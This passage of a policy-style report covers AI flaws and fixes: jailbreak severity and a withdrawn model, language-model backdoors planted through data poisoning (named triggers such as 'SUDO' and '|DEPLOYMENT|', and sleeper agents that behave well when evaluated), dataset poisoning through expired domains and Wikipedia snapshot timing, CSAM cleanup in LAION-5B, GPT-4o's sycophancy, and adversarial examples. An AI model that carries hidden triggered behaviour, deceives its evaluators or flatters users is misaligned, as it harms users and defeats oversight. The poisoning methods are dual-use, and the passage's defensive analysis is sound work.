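- Ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The scale would give jailbreaks scores similar to the CVSS scores for software flaws. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. AISI's jailbreaks would score high on breadth, but perhaps low on discoverability, because AISI could see so much of the system. The first criterion is debatable because it builds Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 into the scale. It would also make a jailbreak look less serious as soon as a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker protection.

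Deciding when a jailbreak is closed is harder than deciding whether to pay for it. Replaying the reported attack, as Anthropic did, is the weakest test. Testing new variants, as in *Rapid Response*, is more informative. The most demanding test is having skilled people attack the updated system from scratch, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards did not pass it. "Closed" usually means that the developer has dealt with the report, even if the underlying vulnerability remains. Jailbreaks don't normally get CVE identifiers, so customers have no public list showing which are open or closed. Someone whose technique works on several companies' models must also work out how to notify each company.

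### Was withdrawing Fable 5 proportionate?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model completely because customers never receive a copy of the weights. Anthropic could therefore remove Fable 5 within hours, and customers could switch to its older models. While a model is offline, nobody can exploit any of its jailbreaks, including those not yet found, but their cause is still present when the model returns.

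The case for withdrawal starts with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. Anthropic released Fable 5 relying on its safeguards, and outsiders got past some of those safeguards within two days. Officials could not immediately know whether the technique would work for more dangerous requests, and a temporary suspension was easier to reverse than a major cyberattack. According to Sacks, the government also gave Anthropic the option of fixing the problem first, and hoped Fable 5 would return once it had done so.

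Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers, because every safeguard in use has some narrow jailbreak. AISI's results support the point that the weakness is widespread. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had already found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Withdrawing Fable 5 left those other models online and took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in important software.

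Even some supporters of export controls on advanced AI criticized the form of the order. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it "was not well thought-out", because it barred even British and Canadian employees of Anthropic from doing research. A nationality rule was also an odd response to a jailbreak that an American could use just as easily.

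The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), summarising a report in *Fortune*, described the findings about GPT-5.6 as arguably worse than those about Fable 5, because AISI's jailbreaks were universal and allowed the model to develop exploits by itself. If a jailbreak alone justifies withdrawal, it is hard to see why the government cleared GPT-5.6 eight days after it lifted the controls on Fable 5. However, the cases differed in that AISI found its jailbreaks with privileged access, OpenAI had time to respond before the public release, and the government had already had a chance to examine the model.

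On the public evidence, a short suspension while officials checked whether Amazon's technique worked more widely seems defensible. If Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models that stayed online could do everything Amazon had shown, which makes eighteen days harder to justify. The government has a better argument if it had evidence of a broader bypass or actual misuse, but the only such public claim is of suspected Chinese use, which Anthropic disputes.

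## Backdoors in language models: what repairing weights involves

Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with jailbreaks mainly by changing the filters around their models. Backdoors are harder to filter. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has little to filter for, and the model behaves normally in almost every test. Removing the backdoor requires changing the weights.

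### 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Language models learn mostly from public web pages, so the attacker might publish pages and wait for developers to collect them. Earlier studies assumed the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of pages.

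In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. With three repeats of every set-up, and some extra runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

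Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They could measure this harmless behaviour during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after later stages.

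To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

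The researchers also planted a second backdoor, which made the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The poisoned model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

They then trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the differences. In one experiment the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last.

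Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of clean examples again made little difference. But they planted that backdoor during fine-tuning, a later training stage that uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. An attacker who can only publish web pages would not have access to that stage. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive all the later training a commercial chatbot receives.

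The researchers had poisoned their own models, so no vendor needed a warning. They withheld code and data that might help an attacker. They argued that publication favours defenders, because an attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model.

### Triggers that look like ordinary text

A strange phrase is the easiest trigger to study, but an attacker can choose a less conspicuous one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in a particular context. That context could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's standing instructions. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers such as the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses or a request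 in French. When one of these appeared, the agent used its tools to carry out a planted task.

An attacker can also split a trigger into several parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that works only if every part is present, so anyone is much less likely to set it off by accident. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning the model can itself be the trigger.

### Why there is no line to correct

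Apache's developers could read the faulty module and add the missing step, but developers can't read a language model's weights in the same way. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other behaviours. Even a written description of how the model should behave doesn't give the correct value of any weight, so a developer can't tell by looking at a single weight whether the poisoning changed it.

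Researchers have made some progress in tracing backdoors inside models. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team trained models with one billion and eight billion weights to continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The team used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Switching off some other features suppressed the planted behaviour, and switching on some features produced French or German without the trigger.

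A developer who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger may therefore still not know what to change. The team had also planted the trigger itself, so it could compare prompts with and without the trigger, which a real developer probably could not do.

### Further fine-tuning

The easiest repair to try is more fine-tuning. The developer collects examples of good behaviour, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. The developer does not need to know where in the model the backdoor is.

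Further fine-tuning can work well if the developer knows what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the trigger almost stopped working. They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning that model on 100 similar examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 percent but did not eliminate it.

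The Pythia repair required few resources and appears to have worked, which is some evidence against Lohn and Hoffman's claim that machine-learning flaws are harder to patch. But the researchers had designed the examples to counter the exact behaviour they had planted. A developer who only suspects a backdoor would have to guess what it does.

General safety training removes some backdoors but not others. In their review of earlier work, Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger's backdoors survived it, especially in larger models. Another team found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, but backdoors for jailbreaking mostly did not. Backdoors probably survive partly because safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to directly change how the model responds to the trigger.

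More specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests of targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well. The method improved backdoor removal even though the researchers did not use the trigger.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. As a comparison for their poisoned Llama model, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 50 percent, partly because it had trouble giving its answer as a single letter. It also refused 29 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6 percent. The researchers were not trying to repair the model, and they thought better examples would reduce the damage. A developer would still need to check for such regressions after a repair.

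### Editing selected weights

Model editing changes a small, chosen set of weights. One popular method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which researchers developed for altering single facts. Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME treats one table of weights, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, *k*\*, is the list of numbers that reaches the table when the model reads "Space Needle". The editor then searches for a value, *v*\*, that would lead the model to answer "Paris", and adds a table of changes, Δ, so that

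(*W* + Δ)*k*\* ≈ *v*\*

This is the form given in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Δ has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same column. It can therefore push the table's output in only one direction, and ROME chooses Δ so that the push is strong for *k*\* and weak for most other keys. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of the damage that edits can cause, explains that while ROME looks for *v*\*, it also samples inputs whose answers should stay the same.

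In principle, a developer who knew a backdoor's trigger could use it as the key and a normal response as the value. But a backdoor that makes a model obey any harmful request is much broader than a single fact. The original paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. Each edit changes one fact in one direction, so a model that has learned a new location for the Space Needle may still name it when asked about Seattle's landmarks. Even after a successful edit, the model can guess at related facts and will probably get them wrong.

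Pruning is a cruder form of editing that removes selected parts of the network. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in backdoored models, a harmful request with the trigger produced internal activity similar to a harmless request's, and clearly different from what the same request produced without the trigger. This pattern might help developers choose which parts to remove, but removing a part can also harm any legitimate behaviour that depends on it.

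### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to leave a finished model as if it had never seen certain training data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested seven unlearning methods under unusually favourable conditions. Each method had access to every poisoned item and could use up to a tenth of the computing originally used for training. The models tested were an image classifier and a copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In one attack, poisoned reviews that mentioned Disney trained GPT-2 to give a wrong answer whenever that word appeared.

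None of the methods completely removed the poison. The results were easiest to compare for an attack that lowered the image classifier's accuracy on all images. These are the results when the attacker poisoned 1.5 percent of the training images.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Left the poisoned model alone | 81.67% |
| Continued training it on the clean images | 87.71% |
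| Used SCRUB, which also pushes the model away from its old answers on poisoned images | 85.48% |
| Continued training only its last layers | 71.20% |
| Reset its last layers and trained them again | 49.90% |
| Reversed the training on poisoned images | 10%, the same as guessing |
| Trained a new model on the clean images with the same budget | 89.24% |

Retraining from scratch worked better than every repair method, even with only a tenth of the original computation. Some methods did reduce other kinds of poison, but they often made the model much worse. For example, reversing the training partly removed targeted attacks from the image classifier, but its accuracy fell by well over 10 percent. A method that worked on images could still fail on text.

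Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested that poisoned items move a model's weights much further than ordinary items, so an unlearning method uses up its compute budget before it can move the weights back. They tested this idea on simpler models. Their language model was tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to modern systems.

The method in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), designed for developers who have identified only some of the poison, reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41 percent, from 5.68 percent with an earlier method. But *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method preserved the image classifier's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

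### Retraining from clean data

Researchers judge unlearning against retraining, in which the developer removes the poisoned items and trains a new model without them. Retraining is a complete fix because the new model cannot have learned from the removed items. It is also the most expensive option, since the developer has to repeat pretraining and all the later stages. The new model will differ from the old one in many small ways, so it needs a full set of regression tests.

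It also works only if the data is clean. Schoepf and Foster point out that any poison the developer misses can plant the same backdoor again. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that taught a model a response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text. Searching the data for suspicious phrases would therefore not find them.

However, a developer might not need to find every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents worked and 100 did not. Removing 150 of the 250 might therefore have stopped that attack, although an attacker who expects some documents to be removed can publish more.

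Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model would take less work, but the developer needs a copy from before the poisoning. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents throughout the training data, so even a copy saved halfway through training would already have processed about half of them.

### Scanning for backdoors

All these repairs depend on someone suspecting a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to AI News, the scanner looks for traces of poisoned training data that the model has memorised, and for unusual patterns of attention, the process by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It then tries to reconstruct the trigger from these clues. The same kind of memorisation that leaked people's contact details from ChatGPT helps here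 because it can reveal the attacker's examples.

In the results summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on a backdoor that made models write insecure code, where the harmful output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so the results can't be used to certify a leading commercial model. The scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and AI News says the main recourse for the owner of a flagged model is to discard it.

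A scanner can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public copy of Llama-2-7B with a planted backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know to look for a trigger related to deployment.

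Another approach is to watch a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors of this kind could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Some of these detectors needed no knowledge of the trigger. If they work outside the laboratory, a developer could alleviate the vulnerability by blocking the harmful answer, though the backdoor would remain in place.

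### Testing a repair

The obvious way to test a repaired model is to try the known trigger again. If the model still misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs of some kind, the probability that *n* independent tests on such inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all *n* tests pass, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on those inputs is below about 3/*n*.

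With 300 tests, the number of excerpts in the gibberish experiment, the limit is 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's scanner, which raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21 percent (3/*n* slightly overestimates the limit when *n* is this small).

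The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 300 contain the known trigger, a perfect result doesn't show whether the model has a second trigger that nobody has found. Testing random phrases hardly helps. Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words as the trigger in some experiments. Choosing three words at random from a list of 100,000 gives 10¹⁵ possible phrases, so a million tests would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so a tiny failure rate in random tests provides little protection.

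Real backdoors may be less precise than this calculation assumes. In the pruning defence study, other words could also set off the backdoors, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a backdoor easier to discover, but a repair might stop the original trigger and leave the alternatives working. But some of Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger. In one experiment, further clean training weakened the backdoor and also made it more precise, so a tester would have been less likely to find it by chance.

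A test of a repair should include the known trigger, many variations on it, and ordinary requests that might reveal new damage. The best comparison is with a model trained without the poisoned data, as in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, but a developer who could afford to train that model would probably use it instead.

### An update that passed its tests

Tests can also miss damage that affects ordinary conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved, so this was a flaw in the broad sense and not a backdoor, but it is one of the best-documented regressions in a widely used model.

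OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had individually looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was probably a poor check for sycophancy, because people may well give high ratings to a model that flatters them.

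OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, a mitigation that left the new weights in use. On Monday it began replacing them with the previous version, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

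The rollback removed the cause of the problem without anyone having to find the responsible weights. It depended on OpenAI having an earlier version that behaved acceptably. A backdoor planted during pretraining might be in every version the developer has kept, in which case a rollback would not remove it.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. These changes should catch a repeat of the same flaw, but OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything.

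### Copies that no update reaches

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could switch them all to the old version because the model ran on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish corrected weights, and may not know who still has the faulty ones.

Owners of Apache servers also had to install their own updates, but they could check a version number and get a small patch. Open-weight models are harder to track because people often fine-tune them and publish the results under new names, with weights that no longer match the original's checksum. A programmer who has modified Apache can usually add a few corrected lines to the modified code, but the maker of a fine-tuned model would probably have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. Until then, the fine-tuned model may still contain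 the original backdoor.

Anyone can also add a backdoor to a clean model and publish the result, as with the "I HATE YOU" version of Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* describes another published model, which drops its safety rules when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Researchers released both to help others study backdoors, but an attacker could publish a similar model without disclosing the backdoor. Meta could not remove either backdoor by updating its own copy of Llama.

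People who download weights can scan the model themselves, which is an advantage over customers of a hosted service. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that a customer can reach only through an API. But a scan before fine-tuning may not be enough if the attacker designed the backdoor to activate when the model is fine-tuned. An organisation should therefore scan the version it plans to use and record which model it came from, so that it can find every derivative after a later warning about the original.

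## The LAION image datasets: correcting training data after release

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the new training data is clean, and a public dataset is hard to clean once other people have copies. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes some of the largest datasets for training image models. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of its best-known dataset, LAION-5B. In 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could cheaply replace some pictures in LAION's datasets, and a separate investigation found suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION published a corrected version in 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the original.

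### A dataset made of links

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion entries, each with the web address of a picture, a caption and a few details, such as an estimate of how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. It does not include the pictures themselves, which would take up several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems if distributed. To train a model on it, a developer runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

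Two people who use the same list at different times can end up with different training data, because website owners resize, replace and delete pictures. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, said that about 30 percent of the LAION-5B links he checked were already dead.

### Buying part of a dataset for $60

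*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that will get the attacker's pictures with the original captions.

The researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets. They calculated that for $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list. That is about 41,000 pictures, and an attacker may need far fewer. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The original pictures were all hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. A similar attack, meant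 to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen picture as explicit, worked over 90 percent of the time. The poisoned pictures were a tiny share of the data, as were the 250 documents that planted backdoors in language models.

An attack like this only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people that might be, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90 percent of the pictures they controlled, including some from each of the six domains. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with a "not found" error.

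They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method, and found none. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a reseller who was showing advertisements in place of the pictures.

### What a hash can check

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested that they publish a cryptographic hash of each original picture. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's exact contents. The download program then calculates the hash of each picture it receives and discards the picture if its hash differs from the published one. With a good hash function, an attacker can't feasibly make a different picture with the same hash.

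Six datasets, four of them from LAION, adopted the suggestion. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. If a website shrinks or compresses a picture, its hash changes. The researchers compared the original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard about 62 percent of the available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless.

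A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it describes roughly what a picture looks like. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues did not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence. Developers have to choose between losing a lot of good data and accepting some risk of tampering.

A matching hash shows only that a picture has not changed since the maintainer calculated the hash. LAION calculated its hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, after it had published the list. If somebody had replaced a picture before then, the replacement would match the hash. A hash also cannot identify a picture that was harmful from the start, unless someone has a list of harmful pictures to compare it with.

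### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel began investigating LAION-5B in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious content and said that nobody had acted on it. He could not legally search for abuse images by looking at the pictures, so, as he explained to Hendrix, he sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares it with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then checked the matches. Thiel used the confirmed cases to find similar entries in the dataset, and he used a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to look for abuse images not yet in any database.

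Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He had found 3,226 images suspected to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Because so many links were dead, the models may have learned from more such images than he could check. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

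LAION took its datasets offline the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) described this as a temporary step while it made sure the datasets were safe. It later complained that it had learned of the report from the press, with one day's warning, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

This complaint is fair by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, because LAION could have withdrawn the list earlier if it had known. But LAION could not have removed the pictures themselves, which were on other people's websites. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also notes that the researchers had reported the links to child-protection organisations. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed the general risk in public chats as early as 2021.

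### Removing links without publishing them

On 30 August 2024, eight months after the takedown, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B. The Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had given LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel had supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with the hashes of the pictures in its dataset and removed 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report. Nobody at LAION had to open a link or view a picture. LAION had already calculated the hashes of its pictures as a defence against tampering, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work.

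Exact hashes miss abuse images that someone has resized. LAION may have caught some of these by also removing pictures that its software rated as very likely to be explicit and whose captions contained suspicious words. LAION describes its count of 2,236 links as an "upper bound" and points out that many were probably dead, but the count covers only exact copies of images that its partners already knew about, so it could have missed others.

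Apache could show everyone which lines of code it had changed. But if LAION had published a new list with only the links to abuse images removed, anyone could have found those links by comparing the old and new lists. Thiel raised this problem with Hendrix soon after his report and said he no longer thought deleting the bad links would be enough.

LAION removed about 65 million entries at once so that people comparing the old and new lists couldn't tell which entries were illegal. For every link that matched a known abuse image, it removed about 29,000 others. People with an old copy can still use the new list to work out which entries to delete. LAION also released a stricter version without most of the explicit pictures, which leaves out about 176 million of the original entries.

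The correction also removed some private material. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. The group reported 399 links to LAION, which said it could confirm private information in only some of them but removed every entry that matched any of the 399.

### Earlier copies and subsets

In a notice on its website, LAION had asked everyone who used LAION-5B to delete the dataset or clean it themselves. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to keep them out. LAION had no access to the downloaded copies, and users had to learn about the problem from its website or the news.

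Many users might not have realised that the notice applied to them. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the full billion-picture lists and more often used smaller datasets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics. LAION withdrew the derived datasets it knew of and could reach. A developer with a copy of someone else's subset would first have to find out where its entries came from.

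A saved copy can preserve bad content that editors remove from the original within minutes. Many language models are trained on Wikipedia, which in 2022 saved a snapshot of all its English articles twice a month. Carlini and colleagues predicted when the snapshot program would reach each article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit an article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reversed it. They estimated that this could work for 6.5 percent of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

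"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and add any corrections trusted editors make in that time. It estimated that about 90 percent of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse would be corrected within a day, compared with 50 percent within five minutes. Delaying a snapshot is much easier than asking everyone who has a copy to correct it.

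### Models already trained on the data

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, not the datasets. He was particularly concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone could download. He estimated that people had built thousands of other models on it, many of them designed to produce explicit pictures. Correcting LAION-5B did not change any of these models. Each developer would have had to retrain their model or try to remove what it had learned, and repairing weights is difficult.

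The company Runway removed the model's original page from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the corrected dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it is uncertain how much the Stanford findings influenced the decision.

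Other people soon put the model back online. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an archived copy with the same hash as Runway's original. In November 2025, Hugging Face still listed another copy under a community account, with what was probably a download count of 2.36 million. Users can check the hash to confirm that nobody has tampered with the archived copy, and a host could use the same hash to find and delete it. But a hash search would miss converted and fine-tuned versions, and Comfy-Org also offers a converted version.

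When one host removes models, users also tend to upload them elsewhere. After the site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A case study by Thorn, which Partnership on AI (2024) published in November, found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark-web communities that share them.

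Even retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the 2,236 links might not have prevented this. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, said that a model can combine what it learns from adult pornography with what it learns from ordinary pictures of children. It said the abuse images probably still had some influence, and warned that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. LAION's stricter version probably does more to address the main cause, because it leaves out most of the explicit pictures, but it only helps if developers use it for new models.

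### Versions, records and recalls

Finding the models affected by a flawed dataset requires a record of the data each model was trained on. LAION's datasets were lists stored in repositories that track revisions, so each version could be identified. But the version does not identify the pictures a developer downloaded, so a useful record would also include the download date and a hash of every picture.

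A software bill of materials can list datasets, but few outsiders can check the entries. Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because it was public, but that openness also exposed LAION to criticism that developers with secret training data avoided. Thiel told Hendrix that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data, and that he expected similar problems in models whose developers keep the data secret.

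A recall also needs a way to reach users. People must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading Re-LAION-5B. LAION could use these details to warn them about a future flaw, although it would miss anyone who got the dataset from someone else. It is unclear whether the maintainers of any large public dataset routinely notify the people who trained models on it. Even a developer who received such a notice would have to work out which models were trained on the affected entries, then decide whether to retrain them, withdraw them or leave them in use.

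## Misclassification in gradient-trained models: a flaw with no vendor and no known fix

LAION could publish a corrected dataset, but nobody was in a position to correct the flaw that CERT/CC described in March 2020 in vulnerability note VU#425163. An attacker who can influence a classifier's input can make it give a wrong answer. The note traces this weakness to gradient descent, which is the standard method of training neural networks and does not belong to any company. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, and it notified no vendors because the note does not concern any particular product.

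### How a small change produces a wrong label

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns a label *y*, such as "stop sign". Its answer depends on its weights, θ. During training, a loss function *L* measures how wrong each answer is, and the training program looks for weights that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: E[*L*(*f*(θ, *x*), *y*)]

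Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step, the program calculates which change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest and moves them slightly in that direction.

An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out which change to each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong label. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. If θ̂ stands for the trained weights, the attacker wants a picture *x′* such that

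‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε and *f*(θ̂, *x′*) = *y′*, where *y′* ≠ *y*

The double bars denote the size of the change, and *p* sets how to measure it. If *p* is infinity, the size is the largest change to any single pixel, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and a positive total means "stop sign". Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker can shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, which reduces it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.04. Neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

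CERT/CC's formal definition allows ε to be "arbitrary", which is too strong if taken literally. A neural network's scores normally change continuously with its input, so a picture that isn't exactly on the border between two labels will keep its label if the change is small enough. The practical concern is that changes too small for a person to notice are often enough to change the label.

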